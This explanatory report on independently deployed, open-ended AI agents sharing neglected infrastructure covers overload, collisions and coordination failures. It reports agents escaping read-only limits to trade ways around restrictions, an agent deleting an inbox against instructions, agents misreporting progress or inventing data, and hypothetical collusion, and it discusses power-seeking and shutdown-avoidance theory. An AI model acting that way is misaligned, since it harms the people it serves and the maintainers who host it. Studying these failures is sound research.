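# How independently deployed AI agents with open-ended missions interact in shared infrastructure

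## Independent agents, unbounded missions and neglected infrastructure

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses a series of actions and carries them out with software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. During 2026, millions of people began using agents that run for weeks, each for its user's own purposes and on models from several companies. The agents have no common owner, but they use the same websites, code repositories and servers, many of which have few maintainers. Research on how the agents affect one another and these maintainers is new, and falls between AI safety, software engineering and the study of common resources.

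In an invented example, several thousand programs depend on a software library (ready-made code that other programs build on) that reads and writes a common file format. Two volunteers maintain it in the evenings. The code is on a public hosting site, and the volunteers also pay for a small server themselves, which runs the library's tests and holds its documentation. In one week, four agents arrive. Four different parties run them, on models from different companies, and none of the agents has information about the others.

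| Agent | Who runs it | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Security agent | A cybersecurity firm | Keep finding vulnerabilities in open-source software |
| Modernising agent | A software consultancy | Bring old code up to current standards |
| Cost-cutting agent | A web-hosting company | Cut what our computing costs us |
| Data-collecting agent | A university research group | Collect examples of how programmers find and repair faults |

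Each of the four parties is a deployer, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and sets its mission. The developer, often someone else, is the company or group that built the model or the agent software. A deployment is one or more agents that one party runs for one purpose, so there are four deployments here even if the security firm starts fifty copies of its agent. The library and its test server are shared infrastructure, meaning systems that several parties use and can change or put load on. The two volunteers are the maintainers. The four missions overlap because pursuing them involves the same resources, whether or not the goals agree. Interference is any effect of one agent's actions, intended or not, that makes another agent's task harder or undoes its work.

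### Missions without bounds

A mission is unbounded if it has no completion condition, no fixed budget or no limit on where the agent may act. Each of these gaps changes the agent's behaviour differently.

The modernising agent's task never ends, because "current standards" change every year. Once the agent has replaced the oldest functions in the library, it moves on to less outdated ones, and then to names and spacing. Some products are now designed to work without a fixed end point. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode for Codex, its programming agent, in which the agent creates its own follow-up tasks and works until someone puts it "to sleep".

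The security agent has no spending limit. An agent with a hundred dollars would have to pick the likeliest flaws, but this one tests every function in every past version of the library. Spending on that scale is rare, but Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw agent and now works at OpenAI, estimated that his own use of AI models came to $10 million in a single month, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*. By contrast, the cost-cutting agent's deployer monitors spending closely, but the budget limits only the deployer's own spending. The agent finds that it can lower the hosting company's bill by running the company's heavy tests on the volunteers' free server.

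The data-collecting agent's mission is to gather a certain kind of data, with no limit on where it looks. It starts with the library's public bug tracker, moves on to the mailing-list archive and the documentation server, and eventually writes to the volunteers with questions.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows how the gaps add up. Suppose that an agent's *n*th proposal to the library saves 120/*n* minutes of working time. Each proposal takes the deployer the equivalent of 3 minutes to produce and a maintainer 30 minutes to read. If both are counted, a proposal is worth making only while 120/*n* exceeds 33, which allows three proposals. A deployer who counts only its own spending lets the agent continue until 120/*n* falls to 3, at the fortieth proposal, by which time the volunteers have spent 20 hours reading. If the deployer's spending isn't counted either, the agent has no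 reason to stop, because 120/*n* never reaches zero. Falling returns also don't limit an agent that is free to work anywhere, because it moves to the next library, where *n* starts again at 1.

Real agents do not follow such a curve, because they have to guess what a further step is worth and they guess badly, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed a long-running experiment called the AI Village and found that agents with open-ended goals invent their own signs of completion, often the wrong ones. Some did needless work. Others declared success early, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repeatedly promised progress and then quit with 80 minutes left. An agent with an unbounded mission has one less reason to stop, but it may still stop early.

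### What neglect removes

Here, infrastructure is "neglected" when its maintainers lack the time, money or authority to monitor it, ration its use and settle disputes over it. The term does not imply blame, since a library can be neglected even if two volunteers spend every free evening maintaining it.

Without monitoring, nobody notices that four new accounts belong to agents, or that the test server is working three times as hard as last month, until it fails. Without rationing, no quota or queue decides who uses the server first, and whoever asks most often gets most. Disputes are a separate problem. When two agents propose changes that exclude each other, someone has to rule on which one stands, and a ruling takes an understanding of both. (Machine-written reports can also exhaust the maintainers themselves, which is a subject in its own right.)

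Some owners with more resources, by contrast, keep agents out. Shortly after Meta launched its personal agent Muse, a large e-commerce company blocked it from its shopping site, citing privacy and security risks, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* lists some big businesses' reluctance to let agents into their systems among the main obstacles for companies that sell agents. The two volunteers could also block an account, but they would have to notice it first.

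One field case comes close to the neglected end of the scale, though all the agents in it belonged to a single developer. In June 2026, OpenAI agents with read-only permission found a way to write to an obscure German wiki and used it to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) say that activity plummeted a day after OpenAI found out, "likely due to OpenAI intervention". If they are right, the agents' developer curbed the activity, not anyone at the wiki. No single company could have done that in the library scene.

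### Strangers compared with a team

Much of what people know about groups of agents comes from orchestrated teams, in which one owner sets one goal and the agents divide the work under a shared plan. If two agents interfere with each other, the owner can see it and change the plan.

Even a single agent needs some of this machinery. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for programmers, warns that two events arriving together can start competing runs of the same agent. It recommends an inbox that collects every event in one list, removes duplicates and passes the rest to a worker process. The security firm can build such an inbox for its own agent, but not one that also covers the agents of the consultancy, the hosting company and the university. The only thing at the library that resembles a shared inbox is the list of proposals waiting for two tired people.

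*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) offers the most widely applicable vocabulary for what can go wrong. It distinguishes three types of failure by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but take incompatible actions. Suppose the security agent and the modernising agent both try to fix the same flaw. One repairs the old function, while the other deletes it and writes a new one. Either change would work alone, but together they break the library. Hammond and colleagues produced this kind of failure experimentally with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations,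 compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Strictly defined, miscoordination requires agents to have identical preferences over outcomes, which Hammond and colleagues expect mostly when one party deploys several agents. Among agents deployed by different parties, it will usually involve one shared sub-goal, such as fixing this flaw, rather than the whole mission.

Conflict has a wider meaning in this scheme than in ordinary speech. It covers any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. Suppose the library checks every file for tampering, which is slow. The cost-cutting agent removes the check, the security agent restores it, and they repeat this all week. This counts as a conflict because a faster check would have served both missions better, not merely because the agents disagree. Hammond and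 colleagues give a hypothetical example from daily life, in which an assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, usually secret and harmful to a third party. Suppose the library accepts a change only after a second account has approved it. The cost-cutting agent and the data-collecting agent start approving each other's changes without reading them and leaving comments that look like real reviews. Both agents advance their missions, and the maintainers lose their only safeguard. The field evidence that Hammond and colleagues cite is about older automated programs. After German petrol stations began using price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the programs had adapted towards collusion.

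The scheme sorts failures by incentive, so it doesn't cover incompetence, which Hammond and colleagues treat under separate risk factors. They also say that they leave out almost all the benefits of agents working together. When two strangers' agents split a job sensibly, for example, they are cooperating in a way that need not count as collusion.

### How common always-on agents are

In February 2025, when Hammond and colleagues wrote, groups of advanced agents were still rare and mostly confined to controlled settings. That changed quickly. Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free personal agent that people can run on their own computers, in November 2025. It became popular in late January 2026 and had millions of installations within days, according to *Agents Unleashed*; Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists sought machines to run their agents round the clock. Many of those installations were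 surely brief trials. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) found early users checking logs and stepping in constantly. One of them, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had to run to her computer because OpenClaw had lost her instruction to ask first and was deleting her inbox. The project still kept growing, and InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports a second version in September with new automation and collaboration features.

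The large companies followed in the second half of 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and its chief executive said on an earnings call on 21 October that over 10 million people had used it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The agent was available only in the United States and Canada, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that about a quarter of users engage with it daily, or some 2.5 million people if the share applies to everyone who has tried it. The user count and the daily share are Meta's own figures, although Sensor Tower, a data provider, separately counted more than 10 million downloads. Users of Instinct, a start-up's invitation-only agent, were increasing by about 10% a day in October, a rate that doubles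 the total in a little over a week and cannot last long.

Cost is the main constraint on deploying these agents. Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, gives entry prices of $20 a month for Anthropic's Claude Duet, $30 for SpaceX's Grok Bot and $100 for OpenAI's Dots. Meta's Muse is free for ordinary use, but Vals AI, which tests AI products, estimates that a heavy user of the free version could cost Meta more than $50 a month. Meta expects to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. Anthropic's guide reports a 78% fall in the cost per solved task on one long programming benchmark between two of the company's recent models.

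These figures show that the tools for running an agent indefinitely are now cheap and familiar, but not how many people give an agent an unbounded mission like the security firm's. Anthropic explains that an always-on agent sleeps most of the time and wakes when an event or a timer calls for work. Shopping, the most common use of Muse, is a bounded task with an end, a price and a shop.

### The AI Village

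Most of the evidence on how agents affect one another comes from laboratories or from a single developer's agents. There are still very few cases from the open internet involving agents from different developers and different deployers. The AI Village is a partial example. AI Digest, a research initiative, gives agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others their own computers, internet access, a shared chat and an open-ended goal. However, the agents all have the same operator and can talk to each other, which the four at the library cannot.

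The Village began in April 2025 with four agents running for two hours a day. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that by December it had given 16 goals to 19 models, and Kozobarich found 27 agents working eight hours a day in 2026. Tekofsky calls the results existence proofs rather than a controlled experiment, so they show what can happen but not how often. In these results, the group often did no better than its members. When OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts, the others believed it and everyone lost more than eight hours. In the few trials where one agent worked on a Village goal alone, it typically did about as well as the whole group.

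When the agents could choose their own goals, they sometimes pursued different projects and sometimes converged on the same one. *Choose your own goal!* (AI Digest, 2025) describes projects in October ranging from generative art to news digests. In December, given the same kind of instruction, the agents first documented supposed computer bugs at length, though most were their own mistakes (*Each agent*, AI Digest, 2025). Outside parties had begun to react by February 2026, when the agents discovered that GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, had shadowbanned several of their accounts, hiding their activity without telling them (*Pick your own goal*, AI Digest, 2026). A hosting site with staff can thus police accounts even where a project's volunteers cannot, but it is unlikely to decide which of two repairs is better.

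The case most similar to the library is the goal of Christmas week 2025, which AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) documents in a summary that a language model wrote and that may contain errors. The operator asked ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. It set no limit on the number of acts and gave no list of whom to approach. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that it was welcome, but the agents instead carefully verified that their emails had been sent.

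The agents sent hundreds of messages, many to people who maintain open-source software. One agent found a way to get developers' addresses from their code changes even when their profiles hid them. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts, and the summary mentions one confirmed positive response. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied only "Stop." Simon Willison, a programmer who investigated after fellow programmer Rob Pike received one of the messages, argued that thanks from an AI system cannot feel meaningful to anyone.

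On 26 December the operator forbade unsolicited email, and the agents turned to preparing code contributions for open-source projects. Half an hour later the operator had to forbid those too. Both times the agents complied at once. Limits on missions can apparently work even when they come late. But here one person could impose them on all ten agents with a message in a shared chat, whereas the volunteers at the library would first have to find four deployers.

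## Why agents with different goals choose the same infrastructure

When four unrelated agents arrive at one small library in the same week, it looks like a coincidence. Whether it is one depends on how evenly agents spread themselves over the places where they could work. Suppose that *N* agents each choose one site (a repository, server or website) independently, and that each agent picks site *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Call two agents at the same site a colliding pair. The expected number of colliding pairs is

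*N*(*N* − 1)/2 × (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

The first part is the number of pairs that *N* agents can form. Two particular agents both land on site 1 with probability *p*₁², on site 2 with probability *p*₂², and so on, so the sum in brackets is the chance that any given pair meets.

A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. If each agent independently picks one of 1,000 sites evenly at random, any two agents have a 1/1,000 chance of picking the same site, and about 5 pairs do. If all the agents instead share one favourite site, which each picks half the time, and otherwise choose evenly among the other 999, the chance rises to just over 1/4. About 1,240 pairs then pick the same site, nearly all of them the favourite. This is about as many as if the agents chose evenly among only four sites.

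Two agents collide in this sense whenever they meet, even if they work in one repository for months without touching the same file. Agents rarely interfere with each other unless they meet, and they meet more often if they prefer the same sites or if more of them are present at once.

### Different goals need the same means

The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps is older than today's agents. Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot built only to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He attributed this behaviour to the nature of goal-driven systems, not to anything the programmers put in. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains why the robot would seek resources. It needs computing power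 to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it adopts both as subgoals. It also gains by acquiring resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from using them. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects systems to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the usual version of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Thorstad 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these aims.

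The library example shows the same pattern on a small scale. The security agent needs computing time to test for flaws, the modernising agent needs it to check that rewritten code still works, and the cost-cutting agent is looking for a cheaper source. All three can get it from the volunteers' test server. The data-collecting agent wants the documentation stored on the same server and an account from which to ask questions, though it has little use for the server's processors.

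Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. They describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. They define the power of a state *s* as

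POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the best discounted total that an agent starting in *s* could achieve, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The average is over many possible sets of rewards, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. At a dead end, where the agent can only stay put, power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay or move to a second state and remain there, power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Having more options raises the expected value of the best one.

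The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose one door leads to a small room and another to a larger room, which contains a copy of everything in the small one and something extra. If a set of rewards makes the small room the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger room better. Each set of rewards that makes the small room better therefore has a partner that makes the large one better, so the large room is better in at least as many of the reshuffled versions. In this sense, keeping options open is better for "most" goals. Where shutdown is a dead end, avoiding it is also better for most goals.

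The theorem covers only agents that act optimally in a finite, fully observable world with the right symmetries. It also counts every reshuffling of rewards equally, although developers do not pick goals that way. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to the behaviour that real systems learn. The version of the theorem that fits the widest range of environments concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run, which is close to an open-ended mission. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, and they have no formal account of when one agent's search for power disempowers other agents.

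Thorstad objects that the thesis confuses showing that something is useful to an agent with showing that the agent will pursue it whatever else it must sacrifice. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He also questions the argument from counting states. If the shutdown state were replaced with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever, the same argument would imply that most goals favour going to Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably see that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them as a single shutdown state, but then we can learn little about how agents behave by counting states.

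These are good objections to the claim Thorstad is attacking, that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Meeting at a test server requires much less. Thorstad grants that most people pursue money to some degree, and the scruples that stop them from robbing banks are weaker when the resource is a free server whose owners have never refused anyone. Shared infrastructure requires only the modest version of the thesis, which is hard to dispute because an agent that tests code needs somewhere to run the tests. However, the thesis predicts only what kind of resource agents will look for, and three agents that need computing time could still buy it from three different cloud companies.

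### Neglected systems are the cheapest place to act

Prices and rules help explain why agents with different goals choose the same infrastructure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs 1,000 test runs. A cloud company charges 2 cents a run, or $20 in total. A well-staffed public project offers free runs but limits each account to 50 a day, so the job would take 20 days. A server run by volunteers is free, has no quota and accepts new accounts within a minute. An agent that tries to save its deployer money or time will choose the volunteers' server, whatever its mission is.

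Access controls at other sites also concentrate agents on the same infrastructure. If 900 of the 1,000 sites in the earlier example shut agents out, and the 100 agents choose at random among the rest, the expected number of colliding pairs rises from about 5 to about 50, even though no agent's preferences have changed. There is a precedent in older automated programs, as rival malware has long infected the same unpatched devices.

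The evidence for AI agents is indirect and comes from one developer's laboratory. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents received identical instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and could choose where to look. Anthropic compared them with agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the agents with the forum found 266 vulnerabilities and processed 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), while the separate agents found 21 and processed 6.5 million. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets.

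Roughly half of the flaws the free group found were outside the core code to which Anthropic had restricted the assigned agents. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Much of the free group's advantage therefore came from searching where flaws were easiest to find, which supports the general point that agents with a free choice tend to choose work that takes less effort. But Anthropic does not show that these places had been neglected, and it chose the 15 projects itself, so the experiment can't show where agents would go if they could choose from the whole internet.

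### Copies of one model choose alike

Many servers are as free and unguarded as the volunteers' server, so cost alone doesn't determine which one an agent chooses. Agents that run on the same model may still choose the same one. Training a model is expensive but copying it is cheap, and Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore spread the cost over millions of instances. As a result, many deployers will probably use copies of the same few models. According to Anthropic, only three things distinguish one agent from another: the model, the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) and the context (the instructions and information the agent has received). When all three are similar, agents tend to act alike even if they have a huge range of options.

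Anthropic illustrates this with experiments on its own models. In an early version of a test in which agents built a computer game, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". At least 153 of the 435 possible pairs of agents therefore chose the same name. That is 35%, about the rate expected if each agent had picked at random from three names. With 100 names to pick from, about four pairs would have matched.

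The other examples involve ideas rather than names. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although Anthropic had given them no guidance on subject matter. In another group, each agent had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a self-hosting compiler, a program that translates code, including its own. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared job queue because they all adopted the same tactic.

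It is hard to know how typical these cases are, because Anthropic picked them as illustrations. Anthropic also gives no figures for a human comparison group. Thirty programmers given the same brief might repeat one another too, though probably not 18 times. The agents shared a model and a prompt, and in the branch-name case they also started at the same time. Agents from independent deployers usually would not share these conditions.

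### Whether different developers spread agents out

Agents on the open internet run on several developers' models, follow different instructions and build up weeks of different history, which should make their behavior more varied. Anthropic expects more variety outside its experiments than in them, for much the same reasons, but it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

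How much a mix of developers helps depends on whether their models favour different sites. If one agent chooses site *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and another with probability *q*ᵢ, the chance that they choose the same site is the sum of *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ over all sites. Suppose that the 100 agents come from four developers, 25 from each, and that each developer's agents choose a different favourite site half the time. Agents from different developers then rarely choose the same site, and the expected number of colliding pairs falls from about 1,240 to about 300. This is still about sixty times the figure for an even spread. If all four developers' models favour the same site, the number stays at about 1,240.

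The best evidence on which case is closer to reality comes from a study of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so the variety that comes from using different models may shrink as models improve.

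These figures leave out the questions that both models got right. But agents can collide when they make the same choice, whether or not it is a mistake. If one server is the cheapest, for example, every competent agent should find it.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market, which is closer to choosing a site. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm drew its model at random from a pool spanning five developers, about 20% got none, because the models tended to rank the same people highly. Some of that overlap is probably justified, since some applicants suit a job better than others.

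*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found close agreement in forecasting too. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rise and fall in step. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. The result held when the researchers left out questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data. But the human range comes from older research, and the questions themselves may explain part of the correlation, because two forecasters who both say 50% make the same error whatever the outcome.

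Choosing where to work is more open-ended than answering a quiz, and the evidence that models respond alike to open-ended requests is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on 100 such requests and found that models from different developers often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with the same long phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) argues that the original study set too low a bar by comparing answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Even among answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but the critique leaves open whether the effect is real.

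The critique also found that prompting reliably increases the measured variety of answers, which supports the view that different deployers' instructions will lead agents to make more varied choices. There is some evidence against this for programming, the work most relevant to the library. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that code written by a single model varies less than the code in its training data, and that changing the prompt did not fix this.

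None of these studies observed agents choosing a library, a tool or a website. They support the narrower claim that models from different developers, given the same question, choose alike much more often than chance would predict, and that switching developers does little to prevent this. How alike they choose when their missions and histories differ is unknown. Similarity between models could therefore explain why ten security firms' agents choose the same library, even if the firms use models from different developers. It is a weaker explanation for why the security agent meets the data-collecting agent, which is probably due more to an open server having something both can use.

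### Visitors that do not leave

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of agents, but open-ended missions make that number grow. Anthropic observes that agents work until they complete their objective or hit a roadblock, and that more capable models last longer partly because they get past more roadblocks on their own. An agent without a completion condition can stop only when it hits a roadblock or its deployer stops it, and a neglected server has few roadblocks.

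The average number of visitors at a site equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they stay on average (Little's law). Suppose two agents a week find the library. If each stays for one day, the average number present is 0.3, so there are usually none there. If none leave, there are 104 after a year, and they form 5,356 pairs.

In practice some agents will leave, because their deployers lose interest or run out of money, and because agents sometimes declare success early, as they did in the AI Village. If two agents arrive each week and 5% of those present leave, the number levels off at 40. If only 1% leave, it levels off at 200. Agents then stay five times as long on average, but the number of pairs is about 25 times as high, rising from 780 to 19,900.

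Always-on agents sleep most of the time. If two agents are each awake for 5% of the day at unrelated times, they overlap for less than four minutes a day on average. This makes them less likely to overload a server together, unless something like a new library release wakes them at the same time. It does much less to prevent contradictory changes, because a change one agent makes on Monday is still there when another wakes on Thursday.

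## Overload when many agents draw on a fixed capacity

Two agents can slow each other down without touching the same file. If both run tests on the volunteers' server, each makes the other wait, and the wait grows much faster than the load.

Suppose the server completes 100 test runs an hour on average, one at a time, and the runs arrive at random moments and vary randomly in length. The simplest standard model of a queue then gives

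mean time in system = 1/(service rate − arrival rate)

The time in system includes the wait and the run. At 80 arrivals an hour, it is 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes. At 95, it is 12 minutes. At 100, it grows without limit because the server has no spare capacity to make up for the time it spends idle.

An agent deciding whether to send one more run has reason to consider its own wait, but the run also delays other agents' runs. If λ is the arrival rate and μ the service rate, all the runs together spend λ/(μ − λ) hours in the system for every hour that passes, and one more arrival an hour raises that total by μ/(μ − λ)². With a service rate of 100 runs an hour and 80 arrivals an hour, the extra run adds 15 minutes to the total, including 3 minutes for its sender. At 95 arrivals an hour, it adds 4 hours, including 12 minutes for its sender.

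Suppose each agent could instead run its tests on its deployer's own computer, where a run always takes 20 minutes. Agents will keep choosing the free server as long as it is faster. If they have enough tests to run, arrivals will rise to 97 an hour, at which point a run on the server also takes 20 minutes, so using it saves no time. At 83 arrivals an hour, each run would take about 3.5 minutes, and the server would save the agents a combined 23 hours of waiting every hour. But no agent has a reason to use the server less, because the others would then use it more.

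This is a congestion game, in which each player chooses among resources and how well a resource serves a player depends on how many others choose it. The standard version, where all players count equally, always has an outcome in which no player would gain by switching alone. But that outcome can be much worse for the group than one the players could reach by agreement, and the four deployers at the library have no way to agree.

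Bounded missions limit how long an overload lasts. Ten agents that each need 1,000 test runs will occupy the server for about 100 hours. An agent with an unbounded mission always has another test worth running if the wait is short enough, so it submits more work when the server gets faster. If the volunteers double the server's speed to 200 runs an hour, arrivals rise to 197 an hour and a run takes 20 minutes again.

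The queue grows without limit only if agents keep sending runs while earlier ones are still waiting. An agent that waits for each result before sending the next run never has more than one in the queue. Even with 104 such agents, the number after a year if two arrived each week and none left, the average wait would be about an hour at most.

### Retries and polling

Many programs do that, because they resend a request when no answer comes. Suppose agents send 80 new runs an hour to the 100-an-hour server and resend any run that has gone unanswered for 30 minutes. The server can't detect duplicates, so it processes them all. If it breaks down for an hour, 120 runs are waiting when it comes back, 80 originals and 40 repeats, and a new run has to wait 72 minutes. Agents therefore send every new run at least twice, which brings arrivals to at least 160 an hour. The queue grows by 60 an hour or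 more, the wait lengthens, and the agents send still more repeats.

The server now works and new demand is still below its capacity, but it won't recover until someone clears the queue or the agents stop resending. Without repeats, it would have cleared its backlog of 80 in four hours. If agents limited repeats to 10% of new runs, arrivals would be 88 an hour and the queue would clear in a little under seven hours. People tend to give up and go home, which also reduces repeats, but an unwatched agent may keep resending all night.

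After an outage in August 2026, GitHub's fixes included limits and budgets for retries to prevent "retry storms", according to *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026).

Agents can also flood a working system, as in the earlier job-queue experiment. Anthropic's agents shared limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

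Each agent's tactic made sense on its own. If a slot opens at an unpredictable moment, the agent that asks most often is most likely to get it. When four agents ask equally often, each gets a quarter of the slots. If one doubles its rate, its share rises to two-fifths. If all four double their rates, each gets a quarter again, but the system has twice as many requests to answer.

This was a laboratory run with one developer's agents, and Anthropic gives neither their number nor the length of the run. The requests were clearly wasteful, but Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so they may not have reduced the number that got through. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on rules could help, depending on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

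### Games with seven small models

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, a hundred people decide independently whether to go, and the bar is pleasant only if no more than 60 turn up. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd. Agents that cannot communicate face the same problem when they share a server with a fixed capacity.

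Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, built a version with seven agents that run on small language models. In each round, every agent either asks for access or holds back, and the system overloads if more than *C* agents ask. Johnson varied *C* from 1 to 6. The capacity ratio is *C* divided by the number of agents, *N*.

An agent's model sees how many agents asked in recent rounds and predicts the next number. The experiment's code converts this prediction into a probability *x* that demand will fit within capacity. The agent then asks with probability

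*px* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*)

where *p* is its disposition. An agent with *p* = 1 follows the forecast, asking when its model predicts room, and an agent with *p* = 0 does the opposite. The dispositions start evenly spaced between 0 and 1. An agent scores a point if it asks and there is room, or if it holds back and the system overloads. Otherwise it loses a point.

Johnson compared several kinds of population. In the baseline, each agent asks at random with probability *C*/*N*. Another population consists of identical models that learn by adjusting *p*. The others mix different models without learning, with learning, or with learning and a mechanism that sorts agents of similar disposition into "tribes". Johnson calculated the results for the baseline and the identical learners mathematically, and ran the mixed populations 20 times at each capacity, with 500 rounds per run.

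When capacity was scarce, the baseline overloaded least and the identical learners most. When the capacity ratio was above about 0.6, the mixed populations of learners almost never overloaded. The curves crossed near a ratio of 0.5, and at a similar point in runs with 11 and 15 agents. Tribes reduced overload by about 12 percentage points at capacity 2, but made it slightly worse when capacity was plentiful. According to Johnson, the agents usually split into two opposed tribes of three and a loner, so demand swings less than if all seven moved together. Once a tribe fits within the capacity, its members can all ask at once without causing an overload.

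Johnson concludes that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm depends on the ratio of capacity to agents. He suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars the same cheap software, while a city with five stations for the same seven cars should pay for varied models that learn.

However, the crossover may be weak evidence about language models, because this design would produce a crossover near one half with almost any forecaster. If the agents make similar forecasts and their dispositions are spread evenly around 1/2, the average agent asks half the time, whatever the forecast. Expected demand is then 3.5 agents out of seven, which is too many for a capacity of 1 or 2 and well within a capacity of 5 or 6. Johnson reports that demand stayed around 3 to 4 as capacity changed. The baseline, by contrast, asks more often as capacity grows,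 so it overloads in 26% to 36% of rounds at every capacity. Johnson found the same crossover with random starting dispositions, but these would also average 1/2 if drawn evenly from the same range.

Some agents also scored well while the system failed. At capacity 1, the mixed population with tribes overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts "won" 84.2% of the time. Holding back during an overload counts as a win, and only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so at least 75.7 of those 84.2 percentage points came from holding back. Such wins would not help an agent that needed the capacity to run a test.

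The baseline also has an unfair advantage because Johnson set its request rate using both *C* and *N*, which is how it keeps overload to about 32% of rounds at capacity 2. The other agents know neither number, although the code uses *C* to interpret their forecasts. Johnson points out that designers can know the capacity ratio before they ship a device. That is plausible for a hospital ward with seven monitors, but the volunteers can't count the agents that might use their server.

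Finally, the models have between 124 million and 410 million parameters and include GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Johnson defends the choice by arguing that cheap devices without a reliable internet connection would run models of this size, but these models are very different from the agents that now work for days on other people's code.

### The same game with larger models

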